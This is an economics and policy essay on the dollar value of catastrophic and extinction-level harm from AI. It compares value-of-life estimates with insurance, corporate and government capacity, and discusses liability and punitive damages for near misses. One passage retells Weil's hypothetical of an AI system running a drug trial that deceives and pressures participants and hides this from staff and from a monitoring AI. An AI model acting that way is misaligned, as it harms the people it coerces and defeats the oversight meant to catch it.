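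On this evidence, the world could probably mobilize between 1 and 6 percent of its net worth in a year. It might reach 14 percent over three years if it made a wartime effort and its economy stayed intact.

The world could pay more over several decades. If it gave victims 10 percent of its current output every year for 30 years, the payments would be worth about $206 trillion today at the World Bank's 4 percent discount rate. That is about a third of world net worth, and economic growth could increase the total. But most of the money would arrive more than a decade after the disaster, and only if enough people were still alive and working to produce it.

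## Dollar figures for civilization-scale harm

Published dollar figures for very large disasters range from about $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic harm from AI under California law, to hundreds of quadrillions of dollars for the death of everyone. (A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.) The smaller figures mostly measure damaged property and lost output, while the larger ones mostly measure deaths, calculated by multiplying a number of people by a price per life. Published prices per life differ by a factor of 560.

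### The legal thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The text, which the AI-law database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), covers incidents in which an advanced model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

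New York's legislature set a similar threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

These numbers are not estimates of what an AI disaster would cost. California's threshold determines which risks developers must assess and which incidents they must report, and legislators had good reason to set it low. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost more than $1 billion.

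### Trillions of dollars of lost output

Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modeled several disasters that would affect the whole world economy. In a 2023 scenario, a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts businesses in many countries. They estimated that this would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, or from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on the attack's severity. For a later scenario, in which a geopolitical conflict breaks up trade and supply chains, their estimate was $14.5 trillion.

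Both figures measure how much less the world would produce after the disaster than it would have without it. They don't include a dollar value for deaths. Both are also small compared with world output. The world produces about $600 trillion of goods and services in five years, and the conflict would reduce that by about 2.4 percent.

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers included deaths and illness when they estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States in October 2020. Their total was about $16 trillion, or roughly 90 percent of a year's GDP:

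| What they counted | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion |
| 625,000 early deaths, at $7 million each | $4.4 trillion |
| Lasting damage to survivors' health | $2.6 trillion |
| Anxiety and depression | $1.6 trillion |

"The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus" assumed that the pandemic would be largely over by the fall of 2021. The pandemic eventually killed more than 1.1 million Americans. Valued at $7 million each, those deaths alone would amount to about $8 trillion.

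More than half of the $16 trillion is a value placed on life and health, not money that anyone lost or that governments or insurers had to pay. For disasters that kill many more people, this value quickly comes to dominate the total.

### How economists put a price on a death

The usual method starts from small risks. People pay extra for safer cars and buy bicycle helmets, and workers expect higher pay for dangerous jobs. The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the sum people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut:

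$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\text{payment}}{\text{cut in risk}} = \frac{\$1{,}370}{1/10{,}000} = \$13.7\text{ million}$$

If 10,000 people each pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they spend $13.7 million in total and prevent one death on average, though none of them has put a price on their own life.

*How large should an extinction bounty be?*, from Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes fines for people who put humanity at risk, reports that the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.7 million in its 2025 guidance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used $12.5 million, and the Environmental Protection Agency has long used $7.4 million in 2006 prices, which is around $12 million today. At $13.7 million each, 73 deaths would amount to $1 billion, so the death and dollar figures in California's threshold are roughly consistent.

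In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine-particle pollution when it analyzed a rule for new gas turbines. It said the estimates were too uncertain. This doesn't change the value per life used here.

### Posner's figures

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied the method to much larger disasters in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He returned to the method in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

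#### A biological attack

Posner imagined a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million, because studies suggested that a typical American worker would pay $70 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. That puts the loss from the deaths at $700 trillion. He raised the total to $1 quadrillion to account for the many other bad effects of losing a third of the population.

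In a talk about the book, Posner described the extra $300 trillion as an allowance for pain and suffering, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*. Under either description, he rounded up rather than calculating the amount. At today's official value of $13.7 million per life, the deaths alone would come to $1.37 quadrillion.

Posner wanted the figure for a test he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent such attacks. If that was the right amount, and if spending should equal the expected loss, then the implied chance of an attack was

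$$\frac{\$2\text{ billion}}{\$1\text{ quadrillion}} = \frac{1}{500{,}000}\text{ per year}$$

He suspected that the real chance was higher, which would suggest that the government was spending too little. He acknowledged that this wouldn't be proof, because extra money might not reduce the risk any further.

#### Two prices for human extinction

Posner estimated the loss from the death of everyone at $600 trillion, less than his estimate for the biological attack. According to Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, Posner counted the 6 billion people then alive, added an arbitrary 6 billion from future generations, and valued each life at $50,000. That is less than a hundredth of the value per life in his estimate for the attack.

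Posner's valuations are hard to defend side by side. For an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million per life, which came to $3 quadrillion, according to Parson (2007) in *The Big One*. That is five times his figure for the death of everyone.

The discrepancy arises because Posner cut the value of a life about a hundredfold when the chance of the disaster was below one in a million. Parson considers his three arguments for this and finds none of them persuasive:

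- **Nobody has measured what people pay to avoid such tiny risks.** This is true, but at $5 million per life the payments would be only a few dollars, too small to observe. The lack of data does not suggest a lower value.
- **People ignore very small risks.** Often they do, but they tend to overestimate small risks that they dread or cannot control.
- **Payments stop being proportional to risk when the risk is large, so the same might happen when it is very small.** Standard theory gives no support for this. It predicts a constant value per life for any risk below about 1 in 1,000.

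Posner called his $600 trillion figure extremely conservative and used it to show that some precautions would be worthwhile even if lives were given a very low dollar value. Wiener notes that valuing the 6 billion people then alive at $7 million each would give a total of $42 quadrillion.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, nevertheless report that Posner's book values human extinction in the year 2100 at a far larger figure, $336 quadrillion. Their 2015 column for The Economist, *On the economics of the end of the world as we know it*, gives the same figure as "$336m billion".

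Both numbers cover 12 billion people, so the 560-fold difference between them comes entirely from the value placed on each life. The larger number treats the 12 billion as the population of 2100 and values each life at $28 million, which Rheinberger and Treich describe as deliberately inflated to reflect the horror of extinction. "Posner's estimate" of the cost of extinction is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which number.

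### The value of everyone alive

With the Department of Transportation's value and a world population of 8.2 billion, the total is

$$8.2\text{ billion} \times \$13.7\text{ million} \approx \$112\text{ quadrillion}$$

But most people are much poorer than Americans and could not pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk. Economists often adjust for this with a formula:

$$\text{VSL}_{\text{world}} = \text{VSL}_{\text{US}} \times \left(\frac{\text{world income per person}}{\text{US income per person}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

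The exponent *ε* describes how quickly willingness to pay for safety rises with income. If it is 1, someone with half the income is willing to pay half as much. Output per person is about $93,000 a year in the United States and $14,600 worldwide. If *ε* is 1, the world average VSL is about $2.1 million and the total is about $18 quadrillion, roughly a sixth of the unadjusted figure.

Wiener suggested a world average of perhaps $1.5 million per life when the American value was $7 million. The same proportion today would give an average of $2.9 million and a total of $24 quadrillion. The total also depends on the value of *ε*, which economists dispute. It would be about $44 quadrillion if *ε* were 0.5 and about $7 quadrillion if *ε* were 1.5.

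The adjustment is reasonable for estimating what people would pay, but it would be a poor way to decide whose lives matter. Within the US, agencies apply the same value to a billionaire and a cleaner. Someone who thinks a death in Lagos is as bad as a death in Los Angeles has a reason to prefer the $112 quadrillion figure, or one based on some other single value for everyone.

The next table compares the estimates that count deaths.

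| Estimate | Deaths counted | Value per life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Summers, COVID-19 in the US | 625,000 | $7 million | $16 trillion, with lost output and illness |
| Posner, biological attack | 100 million | $7 million | $1 quadrillion, with $300 trillion for other effects |
| Posner, asteroid strike | 1.5 billion | $2 million | $3 quadrillion |
| Posner, extinction (low) | 12 billion | $50,000 | $600 trillion |
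| Everyone alive, scaled to income | 8.2 billion | $2.1 million | $18 quadrillion |
| Everyone alive, US value | 8.2 billion | $13.7 million | $112 quadrillion |
| Posner, extinction (high) | 12 billion | $28 million | $336 quadrillion |

The two totals for everyone alive differ by a factor of about 6, while Posner's two figures for extinction differ by a factor of about 500. Counting all future generations would raise the total much further. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* describes a calculation that values 3 quadrillion future people at $50,000 each, for a total of $150 quintillion.

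### Nobody could pay these totals

The United States has about 343 million people. At $13.7 million each, their lives come to $4.7 quadrillion, about 27 times the net worth of all American households, which was $176 trillion in mid-2025. The average American owns about $510,000 after debts. (Most own far less, because a small number of very rich people raise the average.)

Americans could not pay $4.7 quadrillion to stay alive, because neither they nor anyone else has that much money. The multiplication goes wrong because it applies the price people pay for small reductions in risk to an enormous one. The following table extends the $13.7 million value from tiny risks to certain death.

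| Cut in the risk of death | Payment per American | Everyone alive, US value | Everyone alive, scaled to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $13.70 | $112 billion | $18 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,370 | $11 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13,700 | $112 trillion | $18 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $1.37 million | $11 quadrillion | $1.8 quadrillion |
| Certain death | $13.7 million | $112 quadrillion | $18 quadrillion |

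Somewhere between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-10 chance of extinction, the dollar value of removing the risk becomes more than people could pay. Many Americans could pay $1,370, and some could pay $13,700, but the average American could not pay $1.37 million. The world totals follow the same pattern. On the income-scaled figures, removing a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction would be worth $1.8 trillion, about 1.5 percent of a year's output. Removing a 1-in-10 chance would be worth $1.8 quadrillion, three times the value of everything the world owns.

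### Small risks and certain death

The philosopher John Broome raised a deeper objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a government plans a project that will certainly kill one person, but nobody knows who. Each citizen faces a tiny risk and would accept a small payment for it. The payments add up to a finite sum, so the project may pass a cost-benefit test.

If the government learned the victim's name, that person would probably refuse any amount of money, and the project would fail the same test even though it was no deadlier than before. Broome concluded that the price was finite only because nobody knew who would die, and that a government that knows somebody will die should not treat that ignorance as a reason to go ahead.

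A simple model shows how the price behaves. Suppose a person gets satisfaction *u(w)* from living with wealth *w*, and none after death. If the chance of death is *p*, the expected satisfaction is (1 − *p*) × *u(w)*. The payment that would just make up for a very small extra risk, per unit of risk, is then

$$\frac{u(w)}{(1-p)\,u'(w)}$$

where *u′(w)* is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. When *p* is small, the price hardly depends on it. Moving from no risk to a 1-in-1,000 risk raises the price by 0.1 percent. At a 90 percent risk the price is ten times as high, and as death becomes certain it grows without limit. Money is little use to someone who won't be alive to spend it.

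The model supports both Broome and the economists who use the VSL. Broome is right that no finite sum would compensate a person for certain death, so $112 quadrillion is not fair compensation for killing everyone. But the price per unit of risk is stable over the small risks that governments usually deal with, so the total still works as a multiplier there, even if that much money doesn't exist and no one would accept it. A policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $112 billion at the US value, because each of 8.2 billion people gets a benefit worth $13.70.

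Broome could answer that small risks add up. If a million separate policies each impose a one-in-a-million risk on a million people, many of those people will die, and the calculation treats their deaths as paid for. This objection is serious for risks like air pollution, which is sure to kill somebody. It has less force against a small, one-off risk of extinction, because either everyone dies or, far more probably, nobody does. Averaging the risk then doesn't hide an unlucky person who would have vetoed it, and each person has the same reason to want it reduced.

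Shulman and Thornley (2025) use this kind of reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even when it gives no weight to future generations.

### Are a billion deaths a billion times as bad as one?

Multiplying by the VSL also assumes that deaths count the same whether they happen one at a time or all at once. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate this with an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which one environmental problem will certainly kill 200 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Standard cost-benefit analysis treats the two as equally bad because the average number of deaths is 200 in both cases.

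Sunstein disagrees, arguing that the loss of 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he was writing, would be much more than a million times as bad as the loss of 200. Posner adds his extra $300 trillion for a similar reason. Survivors of a civilization-scale disaster may lack the hospitals, employers and government that survivors of an ordinary accident still have.

Surveys don't show that most people share this view. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to others. In 13, people preferred a gamble that might kill many over a safer option with the same average number of deaths. Three found the opposite, and three were mixed.

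The wording of the question can reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 78 percent preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. When the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred to save 200 for certain.

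Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about the end of civilization. But they suggest that an analyst who wants to add a premium for catastrophes cannot justify it simply by citing what the public wants.

Extinction is also difficult to value because the usual data come from people who expected the world to continue if they died. A worker who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay, for example, assumes that their family would survive them and could use the money. Rheinberger and Treich call the method "somewhat awkward" for a risk that everyone shares and that can happen only once.

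The value of preventing extinction could be lower or higher than the summed value of the individual lives. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a family who must fly, and who know that one of four planes is defective, may sensibly choose to fly together. Each member's chance of survival is the same either way, but if their plane crashes, nobody is left to grieve. By that logic, extinction would involve less bereavement per death than a smaller disaster. But Wiener objects that adding up individual lives leaves out the loss of humanity itself, and borrows another economist's description of such totals as a "serious underestimate of infinity."

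### How much the choice of figure matters

In 2000 physicists opened a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people had worried that its collisions might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner used the case to test his $600 trillion figure. He guessed that the experiments were worth $250 million a year, which meant the collider's lifetime benefits would exceed its costs by about $400 million, before counting the risk of disaster.

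One team of physicists put the chance of disaster at no more than 1 in 500 million a year. Parson calculates that at $600 trillion, a risk of that size would cost only about $10 million over the collider's ten-year life. The value of life used here gives very different answers:

| Cost of extinction | Cost of the risk over ten years | Against $400 million of net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion (Posner's low figure) | about $10 million | Build |
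| $18 quadrillion (scaled to income) | about $300 million | Build, narrowly |
| $112 quadrillion (US value) | about $1.9 billion | Don't build |

The table uses today's value for lives but early-2000s prices for benefits. Adjusting the benefits for inflation would not change any of the three answers. The table also treats the physicists' upper limit on the risk as the true risk. Later work strengthened the theoretical case that the disaster was impossible, and the collider ran for years without producing any of the feared matter.

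## The gap in orders of magnitude

At the official American value per life, the death of everyone alive comes to about $110 quadrillion. The world's reinsurers have $800 billion of capital. The gap between the two, in orders of magnitude, is

$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{\$110{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{\$800{,}000{,}000{,}000}\right) = \log_{10}(137{,}500) \approx 5.1$$

Reinsurers would need about 137,500 times the capital they have to cover the loss of all 8.2 billion human lives. Their $800 billion comes to about $98 per person, compared with a value of $13.7 million per life.

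The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts. Each gap is 17.04 (the logarithm of $110 quadrillion) minus the logarithm of the amount. The last column divides the amount by $13.7 million to show how many deaths would use it up. Courts don't usually award damages on that basis, so the column only illustrates the size of the sums.

| Pool | Amount | Base-10 logarithm | Gap in orders | Deaths that would use it up |
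|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported AI cover, 2025 | $300 million | 8.48 | 8.6 | 22 |
| Katrina's insured loss, 2024 prices | $105 billion | 11.02 | 6.0 | 7,700 |
| Anthropic's cash, after its listing | about $250 billion | 11.40 | 5.6 | 18,000 |
| Reinsurance capital, mid-2026 | $800 billion | 11.90 | 5.1 | 58,000 |
| Anthropic's market value, November 19, 2026 | $1.75 trillion | 12.24 | 4.8 | 130,000 |
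| Five frontier AI companies, November 2026 | $12 trillion | 13.08 | 4.0 | 880,000 |
| US fiscal room, 2026 | $35 trillion | 13.54 | 3.5 | 2.6 million |
| World household net worth, 2025 | $570 trillion | 14.76 | 2.3 | 42 million |

Katrina's row shows the most insurers have ever paid for one event, while the other rows show money that exists now. The five companies are Microsoft, Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the first three make up three-quarters of their combined value. Anthropic and OpenAI alone are worth about $3 trillion, which leaves a gap of 4.6 orders of magnitude.

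The fiscal row uses the estimate in *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (Smetters and He, 2026), which puts the outer limit of US federal debt at about 210 percent of GDP, up from the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2023 estimate of about 200 percent. Federal debt is already about 101 percent of GDP, so the government could borrow another 109 percent of GDP, or roughly $35 trillion.

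Adding together reinsurers, the five companies, the US government and households would count some assets twice, because the pools overlap. Even so, the total would be only $618 trillion, and the gap would fall from 2.29 to 2.25 orders of magnitude.

### Which assumptions matter

The value placed on a life changes the answer most:

| Cost of everyone's death | Gap to reinsurance capital | Gap to US fiscal room | Gap to household net worth |
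|---|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion (Posner's low figure) | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| $18 quadrillion (scaled to income) | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| $110 quadrillion (US value) | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| $336 quadrillion (Posner's high figure) | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

If lives are valued in proportion to world incomes, the loss is still about 32 times what the world's households own. Posner's low figure of $600 trillion is just 5 percent more than household wealth, but only because he valued each life at $50,000, which is less than the roughly $70,000 the average person already owns.

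Each tenfold drop in the number of deaths narrows every gap by one order of magnitude. If a disaster killed 1 percent of humanity, about 82 million people, the loss at the US value per death would be $1.1 quadrillion, about twice household wealth and 1,400 times reinsurers' capital.

#### Usable money

These gaps are calculated as if every dollar in a pool could go to victims. If only a fraction *u* is usable, the gap grows by −log₁₀(*u*) orders of magnitude, which is 0.3 when half the pool is usable and 1 when a tenth is.

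A tenth is a reasonable guess for the share reinsurers could spare, because rating agencies' measures imply a surplus of roughly $60 billion to $124 billion. That would raise their gap from 5.1 to 6.1 orders of magnitude. For world wealth, a tenth is probably too high in the short run. The world could mobilize perhaps 1 to 6 percent of its net worth in a year, which adds 1.2 to 2 orders of magnitude to the gap. So even on Posner's low figure, the first year's payments would fall short by a factor of at least about 16.

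#### The limits of US borrowing

Economists disagree more about US fiscal room than brokers do about reinsurers' capital. CRFB's *New Paper Estimates Upper Limit on Debt*, from a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, describes a model by the economists Elenev, Landvoigt and Van Nieuwerburgh. They estimate how high debt could go before the government had to act to avoid a debt spiral. Their answer depends on how it would act:

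| Expected response | Debt limit | Room from today's debt | Gap to $110 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax increases | 189% of GDP | $28 trillion | 3.6 |
| Spending cuts | 174% of GDP | $23 trillion | 3.7 |
| Equal chance of either | 120% of GDP | $6 trillion | 4.3 |

The last limit is so much lower because tax increases and spending cuts affect bond prices in nearly opposite ways. Investors demand higher interest when they don't know which to expect, and a sudden switch from one policy to the other could push the debt beyond what the government could stabilize.

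The lowest figure may be too pessimistic, since neither party is likely to rely on a single method. The Kansas City Fed's *U.S. Federal Debt Has Increased, but Appears Sustainable for Now* puts the chance of default near zero when debt is 100 percent of GDP and at 10 percent when debt is 190 percent. The risk climbs steeply above 200 percent.

The $35 trillion figure rests on Smetters and He's assumption that today's asset prices are right. This weakness matters more for AI, and they give the bursting of an AI bubble as an example of what could lower the limit. Their estimate has risen since 2023 because the value of Americans' capital grew faster than GDP. An AI disaster that lowered share prices would therefore reduce both the government's room to borrow and the value of the AI companies.

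#### Disputed totals and growth

Gallagher Re estimates that reinsurers have $688 billion in capital, while Aon estimates $800 billion, but the choice between them changes the gap by only 0.07 orders of magnitude. Share prices matter little more. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion around midday on its first day of trading, according to ABC News, and $1.6 trillion when the week ended a day later, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). The difference is about half of all reinsurers' capital, but it changes the gap by only 0.1 orders of magnitude.

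Growth is slow on this scale too. A pool that grows by 10 percent a year needs about 24 years to gain one order of magnitude:

$$\frac{1}{\log_{10}(1.10)} \approx 24$$

Reinsurers' capital has lately grown at about that pace. It rose by almost 10 percent in 2025, according to Gallin (2026), *New highs for traditional & alternative takes global reinsurer capital to record $785bn*. By Gallagher Re's narrower measure, it grew from $547 billion at the end of 2023 to $688 billion in mid-2026, according to Artemis' *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn*.

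Growth over the longer record is much slower. Aon's figures, reproduced by The Institutes Griffith Insurance Education Foundation (2026), show $595 billion in 2016 and $785 billion in 2025, with falls in 2018 and 2022. That is growth of about 3 percent a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 75 years. Household wealth has grown by an average of 5.9 percent a year since 2000, according to McKinsey, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 40 years.

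The harm figure would also grow in the meantime, because people pay more for safety as they get richer. If the value of a life rose by 3 percent a year, even a pool growing by 10 percent a year would need about 35 years to narrow the gap by one order of magnitude.

### How insurers compared themselves with a pandemic

The insurance industry has published a smaller comparison of the same kind. Schanz, Eling and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk*, asked whether private insurers could have covered the output that the world was expected to lose to COVID-19 that year. The Geneva Association published their study in October 2020. They compared the loss with what property and casualty insurers collect and own worldwide:

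| | Amount | Gap to the $4.5 trillion loss, in orders |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premiums, all property and casualty insurance | $1.6 trillion | 0.4 |
| Capital of property and casualty insurers | $1.6 trillion | 0.4 |
| Yearly premiums for business interruption insurance | about $30 billion | 2.2 |

Insurers would have had to collect business interruption premiums for 150 years to pay for the lost output. Paying for it with all property and casualty premiums would have taken almost three years and left nothing for house fires, car crashes or injured workers. Schanz and colleagues expected insurers to cover less than 1 percent of the lost output and concluded that private property and casualty insurers cannot insure business losses from national lockdowns.

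The 150-year figure overstates the problem. Business interruption policies mostly covered physical damage, such as a fire that closes a factory, so insurers had never charged for lockdowns. Insurers' capital is a fairer comparison, and the loss was only 2.8 times that amount.

Even this smaller gap was too large for insurers to cover, because a lockdown hits almost every customer at once. Industry experts expected a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. Spread over those years, a $4.5 trillion loss averages $113 billion to $150 billion a year, less than a tenth of the premiums insurers already collect. Insurers could perhaps have charged that much, but they would have needed trillions of dollars in reserve in case the pandemic came early. A US trade association estimated that lockdowns cost American businesses with fewer than 100 employees $255 billion to $431 billion a month. At that rate,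 covering those businesses alone would have used up US insurers' capital within two or three months.

The Geneva Association's members are chief executives of insurance companies, who had an obvious interest in this conclusion while customers were demanding payment. Schanz and colleagues also acknowledge that lost output is an imperfect measure of business losses, partly because governments supported many firms. But the loss would have had to be almost two-thirds smaller to fit within insurers' capital, which they also needed for their other customers.

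#### Why deaths cost insurers less than lockdowns

Schanz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about life insurance. They cite an estimate that 500,000 extra deaths in the United States would cost life insurers about $15 billion, or 3 percent of their capital. A pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu would kill 1.9 million Americans and cost the insurers about a quarter of their capital. Around 4.3 million deaths would use up half their capital.

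The $15 billion estimate comes to only $30,000 per death, presumably because many of the victims would have had small policies or none. Valued at $13.7 million per life, the same deaths would be a loss of almost $7 trillion, about 2.7 orders of magnitude more. Life insurers can survive a very deadly disaster largely because their policies cover so little of the loss.

### Who could pay for what

Schanz and colleagues also adapt a scale from the economist Cummins that sorts disasters by who can bear the losses. Insurers around the world can share the losses from a hurricane that costs tens of billions of dollars. Covering a California earthquake that costs more than $100 billion also takes money from the capital markets. COVID-19 belongs to the top class of disasters, which damage the capital markets themselves and cause losses that nobody can spread any further.

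The next table extends this idea to larger losses. The bands are judgments based on the figures for each payer and on the assumption that the harm is a bill somebody has to pay. The right band for a particular disaster would depend heavily on whom it hurt.

| Harm | Who could plausibly pay | Where the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | A rich developer, from its own cash | Small developers, and the limit of any one AI policy |
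| $100 billion | Insurers, if the loss falls on many policies; a few of the richest companies | Most single companies and their insurers |
| $1 trillion | The government of a large, rich country | Insurers, nearly all companies and most small countries |
| $10 trillion | The United States, or several large governments together | Any government that lenders stop trusting |
| $100 trillion | Nobody quickly; perhaps the whole world over a decade or so | All governments' estimated room to borrow |

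Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows that a leading developer can absorb losses in the first band without much insurance. Victims of losses this size may still go unpaid if no rich company is responsible. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost about $8 billion, and Schanz and colleagues describe the insured share as insignificant.

Natural catastrophes cause about $100 billion of insured losses in an ordinary year. Swiss Re's ten-year average rose from $74 billion in 2021 to $111 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global Ratings. Insurers cover those losses with premiums from millions of property owners. But if $100 billion of claims fell on one AI developer, its policies might pay a few hundred million dollars, and the company would have to pay the rest. Alphabet earns more than that in a year. Anthropic has enough cash, but it has promised much of it to suppliers.

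A $1 trillion loss is more than the combined capital of all reinsurers and about four-fifths of the capital of US property and casualty insurers. Insurers might contribute a few hundred billion dollars if the loss led to claims under many kinds of policy. Alphabet could perhaps pay half of the loss over many years, judging by what BP paid after its oil spill. The US government could borrow the whole amount, which is about half of what it borrows in a normal year.

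Ten trillion dollars is close to what the world's governments gave away during the pandemic. If the United States borrowed it alone, federal debt would rise to about 132 percent of GDP. That is well below most of the estimated limits, but above the 120 percent limit that applies when investors can't tell how the government will respond. Smetters and He calculate that holding debt at the outer limit, 210 percent of GDP, would take a permanent extra tax of about 15 percent on all wages, more than Americans now pay toward Social Security and Medicare's hospital insurance combined.

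A loss of $100 trillion is more than twice the roughly $45 trillion that all governments could still borrow, and about 84 percent of a year's world output. The world could in principle pay for it by giving up a tenth of its output for eight or nine years, but only if most of that output survived.

How well society could absorb a $100 trillion loss depends heavily on what is lost. At the US value of a statistical life, about 7.3 million deaths would reach that total. If a disaster killed that many people but spared the world's factories, farms and power stations, survivors could still care for the injured and support the bereaved. If the $100 trillion were lost production, the disaster would have destroyed the income people needed to pay for the damage.

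## Does the shortfall defeat bonds, insurance and liability?

Nobody could pay for the death of most of humanity, so it is tempting to conclude that bonds, insurance and lawsuits are useless against the worst risks from AI. The argument starts with three premises:

1. A bond, policy or damages award fully covers a harm only if somebody can pay for the harm when it happens.
2. No company, insurer or government could pay for civilization-scale harm, and neither could all of them together.
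3. Such a disaster would also destroy many of the payers, the courts that could make them pay and the people they would owe.

It follows that these tools cannot fully cover civilization-scale harm.

The shortfall matters most for disasters that leave survivors. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, some courts would probably keep working, but nobody could pay compensation for all the deaths. If everyone died, a fund of any size would be useless because nobody would be left to claim from it.

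In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses the term "practically non-compensable" for human extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and harms too expensive for any company or insurer to cover. The deaths of a million people would qualify. As he understands it, the largest insurance policies cover about $10 billion, so a harm can be non-compensable while falling far short of ending civilization.

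### Deterrence without full payment

Bonds, insurance and liability may help prevent the worst disasters even when they can't pay for them. A company may avoid a risk because it fears losing everything it owns, even if its victims would get almost nothing. The common argument that these tools can't help prevent such disasters assumes that they reduce risk only by compensating victims.

Suppose that releasing a new AI model would earn a developer $20 billion but might cause a disaster that cost it everything. If *p* is the chance of disaster and *A* is what the developer has to lose, a developer that cares only about money will hold back when

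$$p \times A > \$20\text{ billion}$$

| Amount at stake | Chance of disaster above which it holds back |
|---|---|
| $250 billion (roughly Anthropic's cash) | 8% |
| $1.75 trillion (Anthropic's first-day market value) | 1.1% |
| $110 quadrillion (everyone's lives, at the US value) | 1 in 5.5 million |

A developer with $1.75 trillion at stake would give up the $20 billion to avoid a 2 percent chance of ruin. But it would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone for the same money, which is about 5,500 times the highest risk that the $20 billion could justify. The fear of ruin therefore discourages large, obvious risks much more than small ones.

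Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the fear of ruin also gives a judgment-proof company no reason to limit harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

One reply is that many safeguards reduce both the chance of a disaster and its size. A developer might build a reliable off switch for its system to make ruin less likely, and the switch could also limit the damage. But this reply doesn't cover precautions that matter only after a disaster has begun, such as a vaccine stockpile.

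A better reply is to charge for the risk of a disaster instead of the harm it would cause. A bond equal to the disaster's probability times its cost can be affordable even when the full loss could not be covered. For example, the bond for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $110 quadrillion would be $110 million.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil would collect the charge through *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victims. If an AI system causes a harm the company can afford to compensate, but the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay for both the harm and the risk.

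In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. It hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing each of them $100,000 of harm.

Ordinary damages would be $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is

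$$0.002 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$2\text{ billion}$$

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation.

American law makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI system could rarely prove. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. But courts have also been reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, partly because the Constitution guarantees due process, and state law cannot override that guarantee.

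#### How many near misses are enough?

The $2 billion is the right amount only if using such a system always leads to a lawsuit. If it did so one time in ten, the company would pay an average of $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be ten times larger. In general, if a catastrophe would cost *H* and companies can expect *N* near misses for every catastrophe, the right award is

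$$\text{punitive damages per near miss} = \frac{H}{N}$$

The company must also be able to pay this amount. Weil writes that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable loss, but that 10 near misses per catastrophe would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. The next table applies the formula to three limits on what a company or its insurer could pay.

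| Most that a defendant could pay | Largest harm covered with 10 near misses | With 1,000 near misses | Near misses needed for $110 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (the largest policies, according to Weil) | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 11 million |
| $250 billion (roughly Anthropic's cash) | $2.5 trillion | $250 trillion | 440,000 |
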